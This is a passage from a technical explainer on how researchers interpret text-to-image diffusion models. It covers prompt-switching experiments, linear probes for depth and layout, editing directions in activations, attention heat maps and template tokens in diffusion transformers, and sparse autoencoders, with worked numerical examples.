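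They did this for about 800 concept descriptions, on subjects such as weather, animals, clothing and style, using five models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1 Dev. Some images contain a concept that the prompt doesn't mention, such as mountains in a landscape, so the researchers discarded seeds that produced the concept under the neutral prompt. Where too few seeds were left, they also used guidance to steer the images away from the concept.

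Their results measure time from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished). The main measure is the latest point at which a switch still succeeds half the time, so a larger number means the concept becomes fixed earlier. For accessories, this point was 0.41 in SDXL, 0.46 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. In SDXL, a switch after about 24 of the 40 steps still worked half the time. Physical traits in Stable Diffusion 3.5 became fixed earlier, at 0.69, or after about 15 of its 50 steps.

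Across the models, style, time of day, weather, season and colour became fixed first. Age and gender usually followed, and accessories came later. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) places layout and object identity early in the trajectories of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but lists colour among the late refinements. The two findings may be compatible. The colour test used the colour of a table, and one colour over a large object is a low-frequency pattern, while exact shades and small coloured details can still change later.

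The step at which a person's age or clothes become fixed also depends on the surroundings. In SDXL, a baby could be added later to a playground scene than to a bus stop scene, while a teenager could be added later to the bus stop scene. Medical scrubs became fixed earlier on a street than in a hospital. Sammani and colleagues conclude that unusual combinations need an earlier switch. An average for a whole category can therefore hide large differences.

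The rectified flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 Dev, generally fixed concepts earlier than the other three. Rectified flow may not be the cause, because each Stable Diffusion model kept its own schedule and guidance settings, and the same point on the time scale can mean different amounts of noise in different models. The curves seem fairly robust. Four vision-language models gave similar results for animals, and rewording the prompts changed the success rates slightly but not the overall pattern.

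The reverse switch, from "old person" back to "person", stopped working much earlier. One likely reason is that an old person is also a person, so the neutral prompt doesn't counter the signs of age already in the image. The researchers found these deletion results less stable and relied mainly on insertion.

An early switch also changes more of the rest of the picture. In an editing test with 88 prompt pairs and 20 seeds per pair, similarity to the original image was 0.934 when the switch came late enough to succeed 30% of the time, and 0.768 when it came early enough to succeed 90% of the time.

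### Generators with only a few steps

Distillation removes most of this visible record. A model that finishes in four steps produces four predicted clean images, the last of which is the result. A one-step model produces only the result. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) includes tests of a four-step model, FLUX.2-Klein-4B, which makes an image in 0.14 seconds. A researcher could switch prompts at only three points between its steps, and *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) likewise notes that few-step models leave few opportunities to intervene.

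The remaining pictures also have to be interpreted differently. At pure noise, an ordinary denoiser trained on squared error should predict a blurred average of everything the prompt allows. Distilled models often train on other objectives, such as matching the distribution of a slower teacher's finished images, so their first prediction doesn't have to be an average. Gandikota and Bau used 10,000 captions from the COCO image collection to measure how different each prediction looked from the finished image. Distilled models had established much of the composition after one step, while the ordinary model needed about 30% of its steps to get as far. A viewer watching a distilled model doesn't see the faint alternatives that an ordinary model goes through.

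The distilled model's first step also reduces variety. Gandikota and Bau generated 100 images for each of several prompts and measured the average visual difference between pairs. The average was 0.337 for the ordinary model, 0.264 for the distilled model, and 0.350 when the ordinary model did the first step and the distilled model did the rest.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, found the same in a newer design. They took a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and replaced its first step with the teacher's steps over the same interval. Diversity on their measure rose from 0.214 to 0.312, compared with 0.269 for the full 28-step teacher, and it increased for 98 of 100 prompts. The last three steps can evidently preserve different compositions if they receive them. But the first step mostly determines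 the composition, and it is a single run of the denoiser, with no intermediate images to decode. Researchers can't reliably watch the slower teacher instead, because it can produce a different picture from the same noise.

### Timing and cause

As with the red stop sign, even 50 predicted images show only when a feature becomes visible. If a cat's face is visible at step 12, something determined it by then, and perhaps much earlier, since Yamamoto and colleagues could read some details from activations while the decoded prediction was still blurred. Knowing the timing may be enough for a program that monitors a generation and stops it when it goes wrong, but it doesn't explain the failure.

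Prompt switching provides some causal evidence, because the experimenter changes only the prompt and keeps the same starting noise. If the experimenter adds "old" to the prompt at step 15 and an old person appears, the new word made the difference. If nothing changes, the word came too late to have a visible effect. Neither result shows which parts of the network the word acted through, or what had already fixed the person's age.

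## Reading depth, layout and other properties from activations

Switching the prompt shows when a word stops having a visible effect. To find out what the network has computed about the scene by then, researchers have to examine its activations. They usually do this with a probe, a small model trained to predict one property from the activations.

### How a linear probe works

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed fitting a simple classifier, or probe, to each layer of a trained network. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points, because a probe measures the network without affecting it.

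Suppose a layer produces three numbers at each image position, and a researcher wants to use them to estimate distance from the viewer. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. With weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) and activations (2, 1, 5), the reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2.0. Training adjusts the probe's weights until its readings match known distances as closely as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then scores the probe on images it wasn't trained on. To choose between categories, such as object and background, the probe computes one reading per category and picks the category with the highest reading.

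Probes are usually as simple as a weighted sum of activations because a large network could learn to estimate depth from almost any description of an image, so we would learn little about the layer under study from its success. A weighted sum can compute very little by itself, so if it predicts depth well, the layer already holds depth in a form that is easy to read.

### Control tests

Even a simple probe can score well on a network that has learned nothing. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network on handwritten digits, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% as the data passed through the random layers. Researchers therefore run the same probe on a network with random weights and compare its scores with those from the trained network.

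The difference between probing a trained network and an untrained one can be quite small. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) probed a vision transformer, a network for analysing images, and got an average depth error of 0.875 metres. With random weights the error was about 1.07 metres, so training reduced it by only 18%. Position in the image alone predicts much of the depth in a typical photograph, since the floor at the bottom is usually closer than the wall at the top.

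Another control replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a study of language models, gave words arbitrary labels that a probe could learn only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), also about language models, six probes for an object's colour had the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time. The control probes did as well or better, which is unsurprising because the task had only about eight colours.

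A researcher can also measure what the activations add to a simpler source of information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) trains one probe on the simpler source alone and another on that source plus the activations, then subtracts the first score from the second. For depth, the simpler source could be the position in the image.

### Depth in Stable Diffusion

The best-known experiment of this kind on an image generator comes from *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023). They studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on ordinary images without depth information. They generated 1,000 images from different prompts, using 15 denoising steps, and removed those with explicit content, visible corruption, no sense of depth or no clear main object. They trained the probes on 246 of the remaining 617 images and tested them on the other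 371.

Generated images have no true depth map, so the labels came from two existing programs run on the finished images. TRACER marked the salient object, the one that stands out most to a viewer, and MiDaS estimated the relative depth of every pixel. A probe at step 2 therefore had to predict the programs' output for an image that would not be finished for another 13 steps.

The probes take as input the outputs of the U-Net's 16 self-attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the image. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and step, for a total of 240 per property. A preliminary test on convolutional layers gave weaker results, perhaps because judging depth requires information from the whole picture.

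The researchers scored how well the probe marked the salient object with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between two regions divided by their combined size. If the probe marks 100 pixels, the true object covers 120, and 88 pixels are in both, the score is 176/220 = 0.8. For depth they used the root mean square error, where lower is better.

| Activations | Step | Salient object (Dice) | Depth (error) |
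|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoiser | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Denoiser with random weights (best result) | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Image autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Image autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first five steps. The autoencoder's activations, computed from the same partly denoised latents, contained much less readable information about depth, even at the end.

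In the illustrated examples, a probe outlined the salient object at step 2 and recovered the layout of a hotel room by step 5. TRACER could not find the object in the image decoded at that step, and MiDaS failed on the room until step 11. These step numbers come from single pictures, unlike the averages in the table. The two programs also received images decoded from the noisy latents, which are mostly grain early on. Using the predicted clean images instead would have been a harder test for the probes, and it is debatable whether off-the-shelf programs are a fair standard.

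Position may explain part of the depth score. *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies* reports that Stable Diffusion's activations include a learned pattern that encodes location in the image. A depth probe could use this pattern to predict that the bottom of the picture is near. The random-weights control doesn't rule this out, because an untrained network hasn't learned the pattern. Conditional probing with position as the baseline would be a better test. Still, position can't account for the outlines of human limbs and chair legs that the salient-object probes identified.

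### Information that was there from the start

The information about the object's location is present before the first step, so these results don't show that it first appears around step 2. The sampler in this experiment adds no fresh noise, so the prompt and the starting noise determine the finished image, and the image determines its depth map. Running all 15 steps from that noise and then applying MiDaS reproduces the map without error.

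The layers of a network can't add information about the outcome either. Alain and Bengio cite a theorem called the data processing inequality. If Y is computed from X, and Z from Y, then Z contains no more information about X than Y does. They illustrate why later layers are still useful with a photograph of a lion next to the same file printed as rows of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to escape only from the photograph.

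Hewitt and colleagues use a measure that takes this difference into account. It first fixes a family V of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty about a property Y that remains after reading the numbers R is

H_V(Y|R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y|R) that any reader f in V can achieve

where f(Y|R) is the probability that the reader assigns to the correct answer. The usable information is the uncertainty before reading minus the uncertainty after. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any quarter of the picture, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If the best linear reader of the starting noise can only guess, it gives the correct quarter a probability of 1/4. All 2 bits remain, so the usable information is zero. If the best linear reader of the activations at step 5 always gives the correct quarter a probability of 1/2, then 1 bit remains and 1 bit is usable.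 But if V contains every possible function, it also contains the rest of the generation process, and the starting noise already provides all 2 bits.

Chen and colleagues' result therefore shows how soon depth becomes easy to read from the activations. If the sampler added fresh noise at every step, the state at step 2 would not determine the final image, so an accurate prediction at that step would also show that the later noise rarely changes the layout.

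Researchers can expect to read some of an image's layout from a diffusion model's activations, because a model that estimates the noise in an image is also estimating the picture, but it is more surprising that they can read depth.

### Does the denoiser use what the probe reads?

A probe with a good score may rely on information that the rest of the network doesn't use. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) gives the standard caution that decoding a property from activations doesn't show that the network uses it. In the example with activations (2, 1, 5), the probe uses only the first two numbers, but the next layer might use only the third.

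Chen and colleagues tested this by editing the activations. In the small example, lowering the reading from 2.0 to 0.5 takes a shift of −1.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), which changes the activations to (1.1, −0.2, 5). In Stable Diffusion, they moved the outline of the salient object by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, adjusted the activations until the probe's reading matched the new outline, and let the generation continue. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same. For salient objects, they edited self-attention layers on the U-Net's expanding side during the first five steps. For depth, they edited all the self-attention layers during the first three steps.

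They used five new positions for each of the 371 test images, which gave about 1,850 edited images for each property. The median Dice score between the requested outline and the object in the new image was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original image. For depth, the median error relative to the requested map fell from 1.02 to 0.63. In a smaller test, they copied an object's depth into another part of the map, and a second object appeared there. When they increased the copy's depth, the new object looked farther away. This test has no overall score because they had to edit the depth maps by hand.

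These edits are good evidence that the denoiser responds to the information the probes found. They were compared with the unedited image rather than with equally large random edits, but a random edit would be unlikely to move an object to a chosen place. The edits may not have been specific to that information, because the optimisation method, Adam, scales the change to each activation separately. They could therefore stray from the exact direction that the probe reads and alter other things too. A response to an artificial edit also doesn't show how much the denoiser relies on the same direction when generating images normally.

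Removing a property from the activations tests more directly whether the model relies on it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this in language models and measures how much performance on the main task drops. If performance doesn't change, the model didn't need the property at that point, even if a probe could read it accurately.

### Directions in the bottleneck

Chen and colleagues looked for a given property in the activations, while Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, looked for changes to the activations that would alter the image in a chosen way. They worked on the bottleneck of the U-Net, which they call h-space, and used CLIP to find a shift Δh that moves the image towards a description such as "smiling". Their models generated faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms.

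Adding Δh alone has little effect, because the sampling formula largely cancels it. With a deterministic sampler, the next state is α_next x̂_0 + σ_next ε̂, and changing the noise estimate pushes the two terms in opposite directions. In the worked pixel example from the sampling loop, x_t was 1.0, α rose from 0.6 to 0.8, σ fell from 0.8 to 0.6 and ε̂ was 0.5. If an edit lowers ε̂ to 0.45, the first term rises by 0.053 and the second falls by 0.030, for a net change of 0.023. With smaller steps, the cancellation is almost complete.

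Kwon and colleagues avoid it by running the denoiser with and without the shift:

x_next = α_next x̂_0(h + Δh) + σ_next ε̂(h)

In an asymmetric reverse process, only the predicted clean image includes the edit, so the pixel changes by the full 0.053. According to *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), the edit applies only during the early part of generation. The middle part runs normally, and the last part adds some fresh noise, which improves image quality.

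Kwon and colleagues report that the same shift has the same effect on different images and that scaling the shift scales the effect. They also found that the images kept their quality and the shifts were roughly the same at different steps. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) likewise put a smile on a face by adding a difference vector in the bottleneck.

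According to the same 2023 work, the bottleneck determines most of the high-level content but doesn't completely specify the image. Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024), in *Revelio*, trained small classifiers on different layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The classifiers recognised pet breeds best from a layer on the expanding side, and much less well from the bottleneck. The gap was much smaller for broad categories such as ships and elephants, where coarse shape may be enough. These classifiers had four convolutional layers, so they could do more computation themselves than a linear probe could.

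### Finding directions without labels

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, found directions without CLIP or any labels. They measured how small changes to the noisy state x_t alter the bottleneck activations h. The Jacobian J is a table of these sensitivities, with one entry for each pair of an input number and an activation. Suppose there are only two of each, and

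J = [3 0; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Changing the first input by 0.1 then changes h by 0.3, while the same change to the second input changes h by only 0.1. The first input is the direction to which the bottleneck is most sensitive.

For a full-size network, singular value decomposition finds such directions in order of strength. Each satisfies J v = Λu, where J is the Jacobian, v is a direction of length 1 in the noisy state, u is the resulting direction in the bottleneck and Λ is the strength. The Jacobian is too large to compute in full, so the researchers approximate its strongest directions, for example the top 50. Their Riemannian geometry measures the distance between noisy states by how much the bottleneck changes.

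To edit an image, they change the noisy state once, at a single step, and let the sampler finish. Adding v directly sometimes produced noisy images, so they add the denoiser's response to it instead:

x_edited = x + γ[ε̂(x + v) − ε̂(x)]

Here γ sets the strength of the edit. Edits at the very start changed broad attributes such as age or species, while edits after 40% of the noise schedule changed details such as nose colour or facial expression. The directions come without labels, so the researchers had to look at the edited images to see what each one did. When they computed the directions with the prompt "lion", all the strongest ones made the animal more like a lion.

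A direction found for one image also worked on others early in the process, but less well later. Some directions changed more than one attribute. One that added a beard also turned a woman into a man, which the researchers attribute to the training data having few bearded women. In Stable Diffusion, some directions caused abrupt changes instead of gradual ones.

These edits show that changing the noisy state in directions the bottleneck is sensitive to often changes the picture in recognisable ways. They don't show that the bottleneck causes those changes, because the noisy state also reaches the output through the skip connections.

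### Diffusion transformers

Park and colleagues left open whether transformers, which have no bottleneck, have a similar internal space. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) proposes that the self-attention layers from the middle of the network onwards fill this role, because their activation maps become progressively less noisy.

Yamamoto and colleagues' system for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium could read details before they were visible, as Chen and colleagues' earlier probes could. How much can be read from activations still depends on the layer and the noise level. *No Other Representation Component Is Needed* (2025) found that activations in two transformer designs generally became more informative in deeper layers and at lower noise.

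Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong*, compared activations between two images to find matching parts, such as the same part of two different animals. They found that readability falls again in the last layers, as it does in U-Nets. They argue that a major cause is the new signal these layers add to encode the network's output, whereas the usual explanation is that later layers deal with finer detail. Adding a trainable linear layer to the test improved results most for the last layers, which suggests that much of the information was still there in a less convenient form.

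In another of their experiments, removing signals that helped the model denoise made its activations easier to read, as measured by the matching score. Each transformer block contains an attention layer and a small network, called an MLP, that processes each position separately. When the researchers removed the MLP outputs in the early blocks, the denoising error rose from 0.385 to 0.418, but the matching score improved. Removing them from the same number of later blocks raised the error to 0.426 and lowered the matching score.

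Probe accuracy also depends on what the model was trained to predict. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) used linear probes to identify the category of an image with 50% noise in two models that work directly on pixels. In the best layer of the model trained to predict the clean image, the probes were right 35.05% of the time, compared with 6.80% for the model trained to predict velocity. *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* (2026) found that linear probes could recover the clean image itself from early layers of other models that predict clean images. A low score for one model can therefore reflect its training target more than any property common to diffusion transformers.

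Most of these experiments concern categories and matching parts, so they don't show that Chen and colleagues' depth result holds for a large transformer. Meng and colleagues also caution that their networks are far smaller than FLUX or Qwen-Image.

Interventions also work in transformers. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) identified a few channels with unusually large activations and copied them from one generation to another that had the same starting noise but a different prompt. This transferred attributes of the first image to the second while preserving the second's structure, in tests on five transformer models with 3,515 pairs of prompts. But the information that controls layout may lie outside the image positions. Mazur and colleagues moved a red object to the right half of the picture in 85% of generations by changing "left" and "right" features at the text positions,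 but found no clearly interpretable spatial features at the image positions.

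## What attention to the prompt reveals

Changing features at the text positions can move an object in an image generated by FLUX.1. Information from the words reaches the image through attention, which gives every image position an explicit set of weights over the words of the prompt. Software can draw those weights as a heat map for each word, and such maps are a common way to explain a generated image.

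### How the weights arise

In a U-Net's cross-attention layer, the network computes one list of numbers, called a query, for each image position. For each word it computes two lists, a key and a value. The query and the keys determine how much of each word's value the position takes in. For image position i and word j,

score_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

weight_ij = exp(score_ij) / (sum of exp(score) over all words)

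output_i = sum over all words of weight_ij × v_j

The dot in the first line means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and d is the length of each list. The second line, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 at each image position.

Take the prompt "a red cup on a table" and keep only the words "red", "cup" and "table". Position A lies where the cup will appear and has the query (2, 0). Position B lies where the table will appear and has the query (0, 2). The keys are (0.5, 0.5) for "red", (1, 0) for "cup" and (0, 1) for "table". Leaving out the division by √d to keep the numbers simple, the scores at A are 1, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "cup" gets a weight of 7.39/11.11 = 0.665. The full set of weights is:

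| Image position | red | cup | table |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (cup) | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| B (table) | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 |

Suppose each word's value is a single number that makes a position redder, with 2 for "red" and 0 for the other two words. Both positions then receive 0.245 × 2 = 0.49.

Each column of this table is a heat map for one word. The map for "cup" is bright at A and dark at B, while the map for "red" is equally bright at both. With 32 × 32 image positions, a column has 1,024 weights, which a program arranges in a grid and enlarges to the size of the picture. A real layer does this calculation in several parallel units called attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Generating one image therefore produces a map of each word for every head, layer and denoising step, and the single heat map usually shown is an average over many of them.

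The weights at a position must add up to 1, so they must be assigned somewhere even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to that position. Some of the brightness in a word's attention map may reflect this constraint rather than any use of the word.

### Word maps for Stable Diffusion

DAAM, a tool that Raphael Tang and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes word maps by combining the weights from the U-Net's cross-attention layers. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) later compared such maps with outlines that people had drawn around objects in photographs. It scored the match by intersection over union, the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If a map marks 100 pixels, the object covers 120 and they share 88, the score is 88/132, or 67%. The maps often found the object, but their accuracy depended heavily on the model. On 4,276 photographs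 that mostly show one central object, DAAM averaged 64.6% with SDXL and 47.6% with Stable Diffusion 2.

An attention map can match an object's outline even if the attention weights didn't put the object there. Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that Hertz and colleagues published in the same year as DAAM, provides better evidence that the weights affect where objects appear. It generates an image, stores the attention maps, and reuses them while generating again with an edited prompt, without retraining the model. If "cup" becomes "bowl", the bowl tends to appear where the cup was, because the stored maps fix where each word has its effect. Reusing the maps keeps the layout while the appearance changes, so in a U-Net the maps help to determine the layout.

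### Joint attention

In the joint attention of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, each position divides its weight among both text and image positions. Suppose position A in the example can also attend to a neighbouring image position with a score of 3. The exponentials now add up to 31.2, and the three words together get only 36% of the weight instead of all of it.

Cross-attention in a U-Net leaves the encoded prompt unchanged, as *FairFlow* points out, but joint attention also updates the text positions, which soon hold a mixture, as in the baseball bat example. A heat map for "cup" from a late layer therefore shows attention to whatever that position holds by then.

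Raw attention maps are also limited to the words in the prompt. To get a map for "sky", a researcher would have to add "sky" to the prompt, which would change the picture. Helbling and colleagues' method, ConceptAttention, avoids this by sending extra words through the network alongside the prompt. The model processes these concept words with its existing text weights. At each layer, the concept words take in information from the image and from one another, but no information passes from them to the image or the prompt, so the picture stays the same.

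To make the maps, the method compares the outputs of attention instead of the weights. For image output o_x and concept outputs o_c, the map is

softmax(o_x · o_c), taken over the concepts

Suppose an image position's output is (1, 2) and the concept outputs are (0, 1) for "cat" and (1, 0) for "sky". The dot products give scores of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "sky", which a softmax converts to 0.73 and 0.27. The final map is an average over layers.

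Helbling and colleagues tested this on FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1, using real photographs with added noise. They gave the method the name of the object in each photograph and a few fixed background words such as "grass". The baselines included the attention maps of DINO, a network for analysing images, and TextSpan, which finds objects with CLIP. All scores are average intersection over union, in per cent.

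| Method | ImageNet photographs, one main object | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention (FLUX.1) | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| DINO attention | 69.4 | 64.3 | not applicable |
| DAAM (SDXL) | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Raw attention weights (FLUX.1) | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| TextSpan (CLIP) | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |

The lead over DINO on the ImageNet photographs is small, although DINO can't map a chosen word. The comparison with FLUX.1's own attention weights is more informative because both sets of maps come from the same network. Switching from weights to outputs raised the score by 11 points. One likely reason is that a weight shows only how well a query matches a key, while the output also reflects the information that position received.

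Since a concept word in ConceptAttention can't affect the image, its map can't show what caused anything in the image. The method works more like a probe that locates what the network represents as a cat, whether or not the prompt mentioned one. In this test, the cats were in photographs that FLUX.1 hadn't generated.

### Meaning that moves away from its words

Qwen-Image and other recent generators encode the prompt with a chat model, which takes text in a conversational format, so the program wraps the prompt in extra tokens, called template tokens. In Qwen-Image, five of them reach the denoiser: a marker that closes the user's message, a marker that opens the reply, the word "assistant" and two line breaks. They are the same for every prompt.

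Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, found that template tokens attract most of the attention to text when prompts are short. Over 553 short prompts, 76% of the attention from Qwen-Image's image positions to text went to the five template tokens. Each of them received 6.4 times as much as an average prompt token. With prompts averaging 82 tokens, the template's share fell to 29%, but the ratio per token rose to 7.2. For the short prompts, the share was 92% in FLUX.2, which has 33 template tokens, and 67% in Krea-2-Turbo. Heat maps for the words of a short prompt therefore leave out most of the attention to text.

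An attention sink is a position that draws a lot of attention but has little content. The template tokens fit this description when they leave the text encoder. Li and colleagues averaged them over 100 prompts and substituted the average in 40 other prompts. The median similarity between the resulting image and the original was 0.99, where 1 means identical. A few images changed drastically, but classifier-free guidance mostly restored the intended object.

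The template tokens seem to acquire content inside the denoiser. Li and colleagues ran a single denoising step of a fast version of Qwen-Image-2512 with the prompt "An apple". They stopped the template positions from attending to the words of the prompt, in one block and then in progressively more of the 60, and the apple remained. When they cut off the template positions' attention to the image positions instead, the apple disappeared once the first two blocks were affected. They conclude that the word "apple" acts on the image positions in the first block, the template positions pick up information about the apple from the image positions in the second, and later blocks get it from the template positions.

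The image positions far outnumber the words, so cutting them off is a much larger disturbance. Some of the damage may come from the size of the disturbance rather than from the loss of the apple in particular. Blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere, as a control, would help to separate the two effects.

In a second test, Li and colleagues ran the same model on "An apple" and "A banana", then copied queries, keys and values from the banana run into the apple run, one group of heads at a time. They got a banana after copying about 18% of the 1,440 heads when they started with those that attend least to the prompt's words, but failed to get one when they started with those that attend most. Heads with strong attention to the words also mattered fairly little late in generation. When the researchers chose a quarter of all heads for their strong attention to the words and switched them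 off during the last 80% of the steps, the GenEval score fell only from 76.1 to 74.7.

The banana test is weaker evidence for the template tokens than it may seem, because copying a head also copies what it computes at the image positions. When the researchers copied only the numbers at the template positions, the apple soon broke down, but no banana appeared. Instead, the image drifted towards the portrait of a person that the model draws without a prompt. Copying only the numbers at the prompt's words never produced a banana, and it left the apple almost unchanged until nearly all the blocks were affected. The model seems to need the template positions to maintain the apple, but much of what makes it an apple is at the image positions, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

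An experiment on Stable Diffusion 3, whose encoders use no chat template, found sinks to be less important. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) blocked the position that drew the most attention in each head at each step. In a middle layer, these positions drew about 9.5% of all attention, yet blocking them changed a standard measure of how well the image matches the prompt by −0.0005, which is indistinguishable from zero. The images did change, about six times as much as when they blocked random positions. Blocking ten or more positions per head still did not noticeably weaken the match with the prompt, but it did affect a score that predicts human preferences.

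The two results may not conflict. In their main tests, Wu and Summa blocked one to five positions per head in one to three layers, so the same information could have reached the image through other layers. Their measure of the match is also coarse and could easily miss a colour that has moved from one object to another. They recommend also using finer tests of composition. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that some text tokens in large joint-attention models have unusually large activations and may store general information about the image, so the behaviour may not require a chat template. *TSGate* (2026) criticises studies of sinks in diffusion transformers for not examining what practical problems the sinks cause.

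Work on FLUX.1 Dev also suggests that the mixed text and image information affects the picture. For a prompt such as "People with 3D holograms", the unmodified model tends to produce a narrow set of pictures. In *On-the-fly Repulsion in the Contextual Space for Rich Diversity in Diffusion Transformers*, Dahary, Koren and colleagues (2026) produced more varied ones by pushing the representations apart in what they call the Contextual Space, the channels where text and image tokens exchange information. Dahary and others followed this in October 2026 with *Learning to read the contextual tokens in diffusion transformers*, which Yamamoto and colleagues cite.

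### A colour on the wrong object

Suppose a user asks for "a red cup on a table" and gets a white cup on a red table. If the heat map for "red" is bright over the table, attention may have put the colour in the wrong place. But the table may also have turned red first. Queries come from the current state of the image, so a position that is already red may match the key for "red" more strongly. A map averaged over all steps can't distinguish these possibilities. Maps from steps before the colour appears are better evidence that attention caused the mistake, though they still show only a correlation.

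A researcher can test the explanation by generating the image again from the same noise, with the weights for "red" lowered over the table. If the table loses its colour, those weights were part of the cause. Such interventions often work in U-Nets. Helbling and colleagues cite studies in which changing cross-attention maps helped models assign attributes to the correct objects. One of them, Attend-and-Excite (2023), strengthens attention to neglected words during generation, and Wu and Summa credit it with making the requested objects appear more often. A heat map explains a detail to the extent that changing the weights changes that detail. Without such a test, the map shows only where the model could have sent information from a word.

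Even a successful test shows only that attention carried the colour to the table, not why the table's queries matched the key for "red".

The heat map can also look normal when the colour is wrong. In the worked example, "red" has the same weight at both positions. Suppose the text encoder has mixed some redness into "table", changing its value from 0 to 1 but leaving all the keys the same. The cup's position then takes in 0.245 × 2 + 0.090 × 1 = 0.58, and the table's takes in 0.245 × 2 + 0.665 × 1 = 1.155. The table gets about twice as much red as the cup, but the heat maps are unchanged because the weights don't depend on the values.

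Text encoders sometimes mix the meaning of one word into the token for another. *Follow the Flow* (2026) moved encoded tokens between prompts to find out what each one contributes to the image. The token "dog" in "a green dog" carried no visual information about green, but "pool" in "a pool by a table" represented a pool table. A researcher who looked only at the attention map for "pool" would see attention in the right place and miss the error, which happened before the denoiser started.

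When the encoder keeps the words separate, the denoiser has to attach the colour to the cup. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion transformers commonly rely on only two fairly simple aspects of the encoded text, one of which is the merging of word fragments into whole words. These models may therefore make little use of the encoder's information about which adjective belongs to which noun. Colour errors could then arise in the denoiser even when the encoding is correct.

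Heat maps help less with such errors in a diffusion transformer than in a U-Net. If colours follow the route that Li and colleagues describe for objects, the word "red" has most of its direct effect in the first of Qwen-Image's 60 blocks. A heat map averaged over all the blocks gives that block less than 2% of the weight. Li and colleagues tracked which object appeared, so the same route has yet to be shown for colours. ConceptAttention could mark the table as red, but that is already visible in the picture.

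The red stop sign in FLUX.1 shows that a heat map can cover the right area without explaining what appears there. The red probably came from the words "stop sign", but the maps for "white" and "stop sign" could both cover the sign. Neither map would show which words added the red, because an attention weight measures how much information an image position takes from a word, not what that information is.

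## Breaking activations into recognisable features

A probe can read one property from a model's activations, such as depth, but somebody has to choose the property first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids that choice by learning a dictionary of features from a large collection of activations. It then rewrites each new activation as a sum of a few dictionary entries.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

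An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder, both far simpler than the image autoencoder that produces latents. Tinaz and colleagues write theirs as

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the list of activations at one image position and b is a learned offset. Multiplying by W_enc gives one reading for each feature in the dictionary. ReLU replaces negative readings with zero, and TopK keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining reading by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to get the reconstruction x̂. In their SAEs for Stable Diffusion 1.4, x has 1,280 numbers and the dictionary has 5,120 features, but at most 10 or 20 can be active at once.

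Suppose x has only three numbers, b is zero, k is 2 and the dictionary has four features:

- fur = (1, 0, 0)
- grass = (0, 1, 0)
- metal = (0, 0, 1)
- moss = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

At a position showing the metal tag on a dog's collar, x might be (2, 0, 3). If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the readings are 2 for fur, 0 for grass, 3 for metal and 1.2 for moss. TopK keeps fur and metal and drops moss, which had a positive reading only because its direction overlaps with fur's. The decoder then computes 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 3), so two dictionary entries reproduce the activation exactly.

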